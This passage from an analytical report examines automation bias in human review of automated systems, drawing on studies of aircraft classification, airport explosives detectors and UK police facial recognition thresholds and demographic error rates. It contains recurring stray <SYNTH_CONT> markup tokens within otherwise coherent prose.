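Skitka concluded that the students in the flight task followed wrong instructions because they did not look at the gauges, not because they looked and discounted the readings. The inference is reasonable but indirect. The students in her scenario experiment had time to think, nothing else to watch and a stated reliability for each source. Few border guards or police officers work under such conditions.

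The car and reactor scenarios also showed a preference for action. When either the computer or the gauges indicated that the reactor should be shut down and the other showed nothing wrong, students leaned towards the source indicating a shutdown. They leaned more strongly when failing to act might release radioactivity. A security alert also prompts action against a possible disaster, so some apparent deference to the software may be fear of missing a threat.

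Divided attention explains less of automation bias than early researchers expected. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found the bias even among people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested 120 final-year medical students on a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. Neither interruptions nor harder tasks affected the bias. In Skitka's flight task, the students with the aid neither steered better nor found the session easier, so relying on it does not seem to have freed much attention for anything else.

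The evidence on trust is mixed. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti's review *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), among other works, for the view that excessive trust is a primary cause of automation bias. Yet the students in the flight task underrated their aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Errors were more common among students who believed the aid made their responses more accurate and among those who felt they could off-load responsibility onto it.

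A study by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues also describe, more strongly supports the trust explanation. Players in a game judged from a partner's past choices whether that partner would cooperate. Among those who thought the partner very likely to opt out, 6% cooperated when they received no advice. This rose to 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended cooperating, but advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. These players had already formed a view, so a wish to save effort cannot easily explain why they abandoned it.

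Skitka and her co-authors proposed a way to reconcile such results. In an earlier study, where all the information was easy to see, people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow advice that contradicted that information. The researchers argued that effort and attention matter more than beliefs about the computer when information is harder to obtain. Trust in the software could strongly influence an officer comparing two photographs side by side, because there is nothing to look up. The temptation to save effort is greater when the officer must make several phone calls to check where a suspect was on the day of a burglary.

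### How reliability affects checking

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that users catch the fewest errors when the software has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Reliability can have this effect even on rational users. Each check takes the same time, but as the software improves, fewer checks find an error, so people check less and the remaining errors are more likely to get through.

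Better software can therefore leave either more or fewer uncaught errors. In an invented example, one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and alert reviewers catch 80, leaving 20. A better system makes 30 errors in the same number of cases, but its reviewers have come to trust it and catch only six, leaving 24. If the better system made ten errors and reviewers caught two, eight would remain. An agency cannot assume that reviewers will catch the same share of errors after an upgrade, but a lower share does not necessarily mean that more errors go uncaught.

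People may also need time to develop this trust. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to make their product credible. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) began a different task with either three correct or three wrong suggestions, and found no meaningful difference in how people treated the next seven. Three cases may be too few to change what someone already believes about AI.

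In threat detection, the same software can encourage both too much and too little trust. A screener in the airport example would learn that the system is almost always right when it gives no alert and almost always wrong when it gives one. The screener could then make omission errors when there is no alert and dismiss alerts too hastily. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* offers some support for the prediction about omission errors, since it notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

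Algorithm aversion could produce the hasty dismissals. In a study by Dietvorst and colleagues, cited by Beck and colleagues, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use it even when it outperformed humans. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats aversion and automation bias as opposing tendencies and lists the type of task and the level of automation as indicators of which is likely to dominate. It also reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. The prescribing study found no such effect of complexity, so a heavy workload is a plausible but not dependable cause of over-reliance.

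### Advice from algorithms and from people

An experiment that compares people with and without automated advice cannot show whether they defer to the advice because it is automated, since they might defer just as much to a colleague. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) compared reactions to an algorithm's prediction with reactions to a human expert's in three studies, one of them with Dutch civil servants. They found no greater deference to the algorithm.

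This result contradicts that of the game described above, in which an AI label had an effect and an expert label did not. The two tasks differ in so many ways that neither result can be the general rule. But the Dutch result is compatible with Skitka's. Her students checked less when they had an aid than when they had none, and they might have checked just as little if a trusted co-pilot had called out the events. If so, replacing the software with a human analyst would not make the person reviewing the analyst's work more watchful.

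Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective acceptance, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits their stereotypes. They found it in one study with members of the public, where it was about as strong for human advice as for algorithmic advice. The civil servants did not show it. They took part shortly after a scandal over discriminatory decisions on childcare benefits, in which the Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this had made them more alert to discrimination.

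Selective acceptance would matter a great deal in police and border work. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags equal numbers of people from two groups, and reviewers reject 90% of the false alerts about one group but only 70% of those about the other. The second group would suffer three times as many mistaken stops, even though the software treated the groups alike. An agency that tracked only the average rejection rate, 80%, would not notice the difference. The mixed Dutch results do not establish that real reviewers do this, but they are a reason to record rejections separately for each group.

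### The effort of disagreeing

Beck and colleagues measured how the effort of correcting software's errors affects the people who check its output. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The workers had to accept the figure or mark it as wrong. Half of those who marked a figure as wrong also had to type in the correct one.

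That small extra step led people to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong figures. But people who had to type a correction also wrongly changed fewer figures that had been right. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint of the article that overall accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it. Once the statistical model accounted for workers' characteristics, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but the fall in corrections remained.

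The extra step acted much like a higher threshold in a classifier, because people wanted more evidence before they objected. Whether that is harmful depends on which mistake is worse. If a police operator must write a justification to reject a match but can accept one with a click, more false matches will probably be accepted. Requiring the justification for accepting a match instead gives the operator a reason to reject borderline matches, including some that are correct.

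Workers' attitudes to AI and automation mattered more than any of the conditions Beck and colleagues varied. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about them. The more sceptical half caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. It was only 75 pence, but a larger one could not have helped much with errors that people lacked the knowledge to see.

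The results for each type of error support that explanation. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke an accounting rule, even though the rules were printed at the bottom of the screen. For one correct figure that required specialist knowledge to verify, only 21% of workers made the right decision. Reviewers who approve a wrong output may therefore be unable to see the mistake, in which case they need different training or information rather than more vigilance.

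The study had no group who extracted the figures without a suggestion, so it cannot show whether the AI made people better or worse at the task than they would have been alone. The workers were also unfamiliar with the subject, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Beck and colleagues ask whether radiologists or loan officers would behave the same way.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues use the contrast between saved effort and excessive trust to define two forms of automation bias. In *weak automation bias*, a person follows the system without consulting evidence that contradicts it. In *strong automation bias*, the person considers that evidence and follows the system anyway. "Weak" and "strong" refer to how much the person engaged with the evidence, not how much harm results.

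Both forms of automation bias require that the contrary evidence was available. Jovchevski and colleagues interpret this to mean that someone with the expertise the job requires could have recognised the evidence with proper effort. If an organisation gives a reviewer too many cases to check, Jovchevski and colleagues do not call the resulting errors automation bias, and the organisation is the more obvious place to look for fault.

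They regard weak bias as a form of negligence when the stakes are high, because the reviewer should have looked. They see strong bias as a failure of judgement, in which the reviewer treats the system's view as more authoritative than their own and gives up part of the independent judgement that the job requires.

The Choudhury case shows why investigators would want to know which form occurred. If the officers did not compare the faces closely because the software had already matched them, the bias was weak. If they noticed the differences Choudhury describes but decided the software must be right, the bias was strong. If they compared the faces carefully and missed the differences, neither form occurred.

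Strong bias is harder to establish than weak bias, which researchers can easily observe by recording whether a person opened the file or looked at the gauge. Jovchevski and colleagues' main example is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, on their own and with an AI's advice. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with advice, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. This improved 29 estimates and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in the other 38. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

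Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's actual abilities warrant, however unsure the person feels. This is their answer to the objection that the experts' behaviour could be defended as rational, since someone who is unsure of an estimate and knows that an AI is usually right should sometimes defer to it, and will sometimes be wrong as a result. In their example, a loan officer knows that a scoring system was built on data with too few freelance workers. The officer tentatively judges a freelance applicant creditworthy, but defers to the system's high-risk label because the system has usually been accurate.

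The loan officer example is convincing because the officer knows of a weakness that applies to the case at hand. A police officer who knows that a search of 19 million photographs will turn up look-alikes also has a specific reason to doubt a strong resemblance. The pathology results are less conclusive. A bad outcome does not prove that deferring was a mistake at the time, and a fair coin would often produce a split at least as uneven as 38 to 29. The experiment shows that experts set aside correct judgements in favour of an AI's in about 7% of the estimates made with its help, but it does not show that they deferred more often than they should have.

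People can also defer to automated advice for reasons other than trust in it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom preferred to use software for predicting reoffending even though they did not think it was particularly reliable, because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that making people socially accountable for their decisions has reduced automation bias, and describes this as especially relevant to judges and elected officials. The Canadian survey suggests that the effect depends on what people are held accountable for. A judge who expects more blame for overruling the software than for following it has a reason to follow it even when the judge thinks it is wrong.

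## Experiments on security tasks

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students, clinicians or online workers, and few of their tasks involved a threat. Two lines of research come closer to security work. In one, volunteers and military cadets classify aircraft as friendly or hostile and then receive advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. In the other, professional airport screeners search X-ray images using software that marks possible explosives.

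### Friendly or hostile aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using three features of its wings and tail. They practised five times without a time limit and learned each time whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to answer, and the images hid some features partly or completely. After answering, they usually received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer.

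The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Half of these advisers were described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and the others as still undergoing it. The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so every kind of adviser was right about half the time, no better than chance on a question with two possible answers. Participants could hardly discover this, because they got feedback only in the practice rounds.

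People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds that included a recommendation. Describing an algorithm as well tested raised the figure by less than two percentage points. Skill made more difference, as people who had classified all five practice aircraft correctly changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who had classified none correctly. Participants changed their answers most often after advice from a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still being tested, they were more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a person.

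Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to be the most easily swayed. They reasoned that complete beginners distrust the technology, people with some experience overestimate their understanding of it, and people who know it well recognise its limits. They gave each participant an "AI background" score between 0 and 1, based on a two-question quiz, familiarity with the subject, and experience of programming and using AI. According to their statistical model, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the lowest score, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% at the highest score.

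The curve is less certain than those figures suggest. In the raw averages, the peak is near the mean score of 0.22, but it is at about 0.42 when calculated from the model's published coefficients. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so in the model the most easily swayed people knew more about AI than most of the sample. The 16% figure appears to be the curve's value at a perfect score of 1. At 0.86, the highest score in the paper's summary table, the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for complete beginners. AI background and the other variables in the model together explained very little of the variation in who changed an answer.

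Changing an answer also doesn't necessarily show too much reliance on an adviser. Horowitz and Kahn's main measure counted every change, whether it corrected a mistake or created one. Participants had classified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly on average, barely better than guessing. Someone who cannot do a task has good reason to accept advice from a supposedly well-tested algorithm, even though the advice in this experiment was worthless.

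Another result does suggest that people who knew more about AI had better judgement. Among participants who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn measured the share of changes that corrected a mistake. This share rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same exercise to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their test of automation bias used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. After adjusting for age, sex, practice results, and knowledge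 of and trust in AI, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

The second pair of figures is about twice as high as the first because it uses a different denominator. The first pair seems to divide the errors by all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The 702 civilians completed 3,510 easier trials, about 45% of them with AI advice, which gives roughly 1,580, close to the paper's total of 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 520, against a total of 516. Dividing the errors by half of the paper's totals gives 18.0% for the civilians (143 errors) and 7.8% for the cadets (20 errors). Both are close to the adjusted estimates, which are the better guide to how often wrong advice misled people.

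The choice of denominator is a bigger problem for the paper's figures on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that civilians rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of trials and cadets in 44.4%, and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. If only half of the trials contained correct advice, civilians would have rejected about 90% of it and cadets about 89%. Rates that high are hard to believe. A likelier explanation is that the count includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it when the algorithm agreed with them, which does not show aversion. According to the paper, the analysis covers advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals do not fit that description.

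If the totals do cover all the easier trials with AI advice, they allow a more informative comparison:

| Changes of answer after AI advice, easier rounds | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| From right to wrong | 143 | 20 |
| From wrong to right (estimated) | about 80 | about 30 |

The estimates assume that exactly half of the advice was correct, so they could easily be off by ten or twenty. Even so, they suggest that the advice made the civilians less accurate and left the cadets' accuracy roughly unchanged. This result is more favourable to the cadets than the paper's own finding that they rejected good advice as often as civilians did.

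It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education in AI may have taught the cadets when to trust it, although they accept that their study cannot establish the cause. Their data give this explanation little support, because AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets' average score for AI background was 0.41, which would be almost exactly at the peak of susceptibility in Horowitz and Kahn's model. This comparison is approximate because the two studies weighted the parts of the score differently. Still, the model does not obviously predict that cadets would resist bad advice.

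The cadets may simply have been better at identifying aircraft. They classified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, and people who recognise the right answer have less reason to abandon it. The adjusted estimates account for practice results, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. Cadets may also have tried harder because the exercise resembled their future work.

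The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap does not matter, because people don't need to know about technology to recognise a wing shape. That is true of the first answer, but three years of using AI products could change how people respond when an algorithm disagrees with them.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still undergoing tests, while the description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the advisers described as well tested were right no more often than the others in the experiment. Trust based on a description is justified only if the description is accurate, so an army that exaggerated how thoroughly it had tested its software might mislead cadets more than civilians.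 Cadets responded to advice from an algorithm much as they did to advice from a person, which matches the experiments with Dutch civil servants.

The exercise could not measure omission errors, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving a recommendation. It therefore did not test how people behave when a warning system gives no alert, as happens with most airport bags.

### Why people miss rare threats

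Airport screeners look for objects that almost never appear. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that people detect fewer threats when threats are rare because their tendency to respond shifts. Like a classifier, a screener has a kind of internal threshold. When nearly every bag is harmless, "no threat" is nearly always right, and the screener comes to need stronger evidence before flagging a bag. A bag with an ambiguous shape may then pass without the search it would have received on a day with many weapons.

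This shift is partly rational, because the same suspicious shape is less likely to be a bomb when bombs are rarer. But a missed bomb does just as much harm when bombs are rare, so a screener who has learned mainly from how often threats appear may set the threshold too high.

In a simulated test, newly trained US screeners found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when at most one in twenty did. When threats became rare again, the screeners did better than they had before the round with frequent threats. That round included feedback on every answer, so the improvement may have come from the feedback as well as from seeing more threats.

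Many airports use a similar remedy, called threat image projection, during ordinary shifts. The X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. The screener also receives feedback, which real threats almost never provide. *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of the Swiss security research centre CASRA, reports that projected images raise the share of bags that seem to contain a prohibited item to about 2–4%. Explosives, nearly all of them simulated, appear in about 1–2% of images. Both remain rare, but a screener can expect to see several in a few hundred bags.

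### Correct alarms that screeners ignore

Explosives detection software could help with rare threats because a long run of harmless bags does not make it less likely to flag one. It raises an alarm by drawing a red frame around any area of an X-ray image that might contain explosive material. In most countries, the machine sends every bag that triggers an alarm to a second screener, who opens it or tests it for traces of explosives. Some countries instead let the first screener look at the framed area and decide whether the bag needs a search.

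The second method exists because many of the alarms are false. CASRA describes detectors of the time that flagged 80–90% of explosives but also about 20% of harmless bags. Searching a fifth of all bags would be impractical, so letting a screener dismiss false alarms saves a lot of work. However, more explosives get through if the screener also dismisses many true alarms.

To measure this, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on simulated cabin baggage. The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A complete bomb has a battery, a trigger, a detonator and wires, which trained screeners recognise well. A bare explosive has none of these and often looks like a harmless lump of organic material. Different groups worked with one of three simulated detectors,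 whose results appear in CASRA's summary of the study:

| Simulated detector | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarms that were correct | Alarms the screeners upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Set to give fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

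With the first detector, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. They would have found more of these explosives if they had always followed the detector. CASRA calls this a strong cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to alarms after many false ones.

The last two columns of the table are very similar, but this does not prove that screeners handled the alarms badly. Screeners who made no errors would also have upheld about 30% of the first detector's alarms. The actual screeners did better than chance, upholding true alarms more often than false ones. They dismissed most of the false alarms, so the first detector led to little more unnecessary searching than the other two. They failed specifically on the bare explosives, which they could not tell apart from harmless material even when the detector flagged them.

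The result was different for complete bombs. Screeners found 79% to 88% of them, depending on the detector, including many that the two less sensitive detectors had missed. They were confident about these bombs and relied on their own judgement. Reviewers therefore help most when they are skilled at the same task as the machine, and can make results worse when only the machine can detect the threat.

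If screeners uphold half of the first detector's true alarms on bare explosives, they will find about 43% of these explosives that way. Even if they also found every bare explosive that the machine missed, the total would be only about 57%, whereas the second detector flags 60%. An airport that automatically searched every bag flagged by the second, weaker detector would therefore find more bare explosives than one that let screeners overrule the stronger detector. According to CASRA, computer simulations indicate that airports could, without hiring more staff, search the roughly 5% of bags that such a detector flags.

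Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of a detector's alarms are correct, and CASRA's summary specifies that they should send every flagged bag for a search. This advice rests partly on the fact that a search can provide new evidence, such as a swab for traces of explosives, whereas a screener who examines the framed area only looks again at the same X-ray image.

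The study varied the detectors but simulated all of them, and CASRA noted in 2021 that real ones were improving quickly. Computed tomography scanners, which build a three-dimensional image of the bag, seemed likely to bring the false alarm rate below 5%. Better machines should weaken the cry-wolf effect, but only to the extent that a larger share of their alarms is correct.

### Hidden bombs and misplaced alarms

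Screeners can also rely too much on a detector when it raises no alarm. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (2022), by the same researchers, Huegli (also spelled Hügli), Merks and Schwaninger, reports an experiment in which 100 professional screeners looked for weapons and bombs built into electronic devices. One group saw the devices in separate trays without software help. A second group saw the trays with a detector's alarms. A third also had the alarms but had to search for the devices inside packed bags, as happens at airports that no longer ask passengers to take out their laptops. The detector flagged 75% of bombs and 9% of other images. Only about 27% of its alarms were correct, because bombs appeared in just over 4% of the images.

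The alarms helped screeners find bombs in devices that lay in separate trays. When the devices were inside bags, the images were more difficult, and screeners ignored many alarms, including true ones, and missed many bombs. They also missed most of the bombs that the detector had not flagged, because the lack of an alarm falsely reassured them.

Huegli and colleagues attribute screeners' misses of unflagged bombs to over-reliance on the software. This is plausible, but at least in the packed bags, screeners may have missed the bombs because a bomb inside a laptop inside a full bag is hard to see. No group searched those bags without the detector, so the experiment cannot show how many of the same bombs screeners would have missed on their own. Each screener also encountered only four bombs that the detector had missed, out of 384 test images.

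A later experiment supports the view that screeners' reliance on a detector depends largely on how visible the threat is. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed the results of 99 screeners, who again worked with a detector that flagged 75% of bombs. These bombs were not hidden inside electronic devices, and screeners found at least 90% of them. Even if they upheld every true alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the detector missed, so they did not automatically assume that there was no bomb when the detector raised no alarm.

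This experiment mainly tested what happens when an alarm points to the wrong part of an image. Suppose the software draws a frame around a block of cheese while a knife lies elsewhere in the bag. The screener may examine the cheese, decide correctly that it is not explosive and clear the bag. Huegli and colleagues call such an alarm a *miscue*. It differs from an ordinary false alarm because the bag does contain something dangerous.

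Each screener viewed 534 images and received 80 alarms, 48 of which correctly identified a bomb. For one group, the other 32 were ordinary false alarms. For a second group, they were miscues, meaning false bomb alarms on images that contained a gun or knife. A third group received 16 of each kind. The groups with miscues detected knives at a rate about eight percentage points lower than the group with only ordinary false alarms. The drop was smaller for guns, which are larger and easier to recognise. Software that detects only explosives can therefore make people worse at finding other weapons.

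The third group did no better than the second, even though only a quarter of the 32 knives were in images with a miscue, compared with half in the second group. If miscues did harm only in the images where they appeared, the third group's performance should have dropped about half as much. Huegli and colleagues suggest that unpredictability was the problem. Screeners in the second group could learn that a wrong alarm meant a weapon was somewhere else in the bag, but those in the third could not. Chance could also explain much of the difference between the groups.

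Screeners recognised many of the wrong alarms and upheld correct ones far more often, so they were not merely deferring to the software. Wrong alarms still seem to have harmed their search, even when they recognised them as wrong. This limits what vigilance can achieve, because a reviewer may correctly reject the machine's suggestion but still have given it attention that the rest of the image needed. As in the earlier studies, Huegli and colleagues recommend searching every bag that triggers an alarm, while keeping screeners to look for guns, knives and the bombs that detectors miss.

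### Applying the results to checkpoints and police work

The screener studies have a major advantage over the aircraft experiments because their participants were certified professionals doing a version of their own job. The civilians who classified aircraft had no relevant skill, and the cadets were students who may one day command the people who do such work. Experience can change how people use advice. In other baggage experiments, novices gained more from a detector than experts, who seemed to use it mainly to confirm what they had already decided. Results from inexperienced volunteers may therefore exaggerate both the benefits and the dangers of automated advice for experienced officers.

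Even the professionals worked under conditions that differed from a real checkpoint. Explosives appeared in just over 4% of images in the 2022 study and 12% in the 2025 study. The figures for the 2020 study imply a share of about 9%. If explosives appeared in only 1–2% of images, as at airports that use projected threats, about 4–8% of alarms from the 2020 study's first detector would be correct. If screeners continued to uphold alarms about as often as the alarms were correct, they would dismiss more than nine in ten. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the range that Hügli and colleagues tested, but it suggests that laboratory experiments may understate the cry-wolf effect.

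Even with a better detector that flagged 80% of explosives and only 5% of harmless bags, only about 14–25% of alarms would be correct if explosives were equally frequent. Hügli and colleagues advise giving screeners explicit instructions when fewer than half of alarms are correct.

The link between precision and compliance may also help to explain errors in live facial recognition, although police officers comparing faces are doing a different task. Nearly all the alerts in the Western Australian trial were correct, so officers had good reason to accept the next one, which may be why they approached people the system had wrongly matched. Airport screeners, who see mostly false alarms, dismiss true ones. If the same habit causes both errors, training all reviewers to be more sceptical of software would help the police officers but lead the screeners to dismiss more true alarms.

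Participants in the aircraft exercise gave their own answer before they heard any advice, so they had a judgement to defend. In a retrospective face search, a police operator starts with a list of faces that the software has already chosen and never makes an independent first choice. The rate at which cadets abandoned a correct answer, about 8%, is therefore a poor guide to how often an operator would accept a wrong candidate.

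No experiment of this kind reproduces the consequences of a mistake. A screener in a simulator who misses a bomb harms nobody, and one who sends a harmless bag for a search delays no passengers. Real stakes could make people more careful, or more deferential to the software if they fear blame for overruling it. The screeners in the 2025 study took part in a quiet room before their shifts, in sessions of about 90 minutes with a break between the two blocks of images. Fatigue may matter less than this difference from normal work suggests, since research on baggage screening has found that performance depends less on time on task and workload than on the individual screener.

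Long experience with one system is harder to simulate. The aircraft exercise lasted ten rounds, and the screeners in 2025 had 66 practice images to learn how reliable their detector was. A police officer might work for months with a system that is nearly always right, and a screener might spend a whole career without seeing a real bomb.

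## Tests, audits and inspections of police facial recognition

Evidence on working police systems is patchier than evidence from the baggage experiments, where researchers had planted the explosives and so knew which bags contained them. Police who search a database for a suspect may never learn whether the software and its operator picked the right person. The available evidence comes from laboratory tests of the software without its operators, inspections of how officers handle the results, and the forces' own counts of alerts and arrests. Searches of Britain's Police National Database have undergone both a test and an inspection. Between the two, the government gave an assurance that human review would catch the software's mistakes.

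### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test facial recognition software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how its scientists used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) to search for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In the 3,513 searches where the collection also held another picture of the volunteer, the software ranked the right person first 3,510 times with no threshold set.

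Without a threshold, the software also lists strangers when the right person is absent. The scientists ran 3,914 more searches with the right person absent and counted how often at least one stranger scored above each of five thresholds.

| Threshold | Searches that returned a stranger, when the right person was absent | Searches that returned the right person, when present |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
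| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates police forces, refused to disclose the threshold police use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says only that, at this threshold, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the collection. If that figure comes from the same searches, the threshold must be about 0.80 or lower, because the rate at 0.85 was 97.4%.

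The errors fell unevenly, and the pattern changed with the threshold:

| Group | Stranger returned at 0.80 | Stranger returned at 0.70 | Right person missed at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% | 9.5% |

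The error rate also varied by age. At 0.80, searches for people in their twenties returned a stranger 5.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for people aged 42 or over.

Wilding and Boffey report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings, which matches the figures at a setting of 0.80. The exact ratio is much less certain than the existence of the bias, because the rate for white women is so close to zero that its margin of error is as large as the rate itself. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about five, but the gap between the two groups grows from 10 percentage points to 57.

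At the strictest threshold the software made no false matches, but it missed 17% of Black men and only 1% of Asian men. Raising the threshold therefore removes the disparity in false matches but creates one in missed matches. It also changes who is harmed, because a missed match leaves an offender unidentified, which harms victims.

A false match harms someone whose custody photograph is on file, not the unknown person in the searched picture. Police held Alvi Choudhury's photograph after an arrest that led to no further action. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found images still available for searches although the retention rules required police to delete them.

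The makeup of the wrong candidates also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated that if searches followed the pattern of arrests, at a threshold of 0.70, white men would be the subject of about 69% of searches but make up only 29% of the wrong candidates at the top of the list. Asian men would be the subject of 7% of searches and make up 27% of those candidates. These figures probably exaggerate the imbalance, because the test collection contained as many Asian men as white men, unlike a database built from arrests.

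The headline accuracy rate is hard to apply to police work for two reasons. The volunteers' pictures were sharp and generally well posed, but police often search with frames from security cameras. The real database is also about a hundred times as large as the one in the test. If each additional photograph were as likely to match by mistake as those in the test, a search at 0.80 would return about three strangers on average, instead of one in every 37 searches.

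### The government's answer

When the Home Office published the results in December 2025, it said the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It added that the two visual checks, by a trained operator and an investigating officer, had always been in place and reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. It also said that it had bought a new algorithm and that the police had reissued their training and guidance. It asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the searches.

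The laboratory test could not support the claim about operators, because the scientists left human review out of it. Review would reduce the number of mistakes if operators rejected most of the strangers, but that alone would not remove the bias. If operators rejected 90% of the strangers in every group, the share of searches with a remaining false match at a threshold of 0.80 would fall from about 10% to 1% for Black women, and from 0.1% to 0.01% for white women. The rate for Black women would still be about 100 times the rate for white women. To remove the disparity, operators would have to be better at rejecting strangers from the groups that the software confuses most.

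Outside overseers had little chance to question the assurance beforehand. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, complained in a statement (2025) that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

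### A threshold raised and lowered

Police chiefs had known of the bias for more than a year. According to Wilding and Boffey, the chiefs received the laboratory's results in September 2024, and Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women than men. The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by ordering a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

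The two accounts of the timing differ slightly. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which draws on the inspectorate's report, says the council told chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and lowered the setting later that month. Wilding and Boffey say the council lowered it the month after the increase.

Forces objected because the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, according to the council's documents, which Wilding and Boffey obtained. The documents describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and record complaints that a once effective tactic now gave results of limited benefit.

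These figures do not show how many correct matches the police lost, because a potential match can be an offender or a stranger. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about seven correct matches per hundred searches for people in the collection. If the police made a similar change and the software behaved as it had in the test, most of the 42 lost results per hundred searches would have been strangers. But blurred pictures from security cameras get lower scores even when the match is correct, so the police probably lost more correct matches than the laboratory test did. To find out, the forces would have had to count how many of the lost candidates investigators had previously confirmed.

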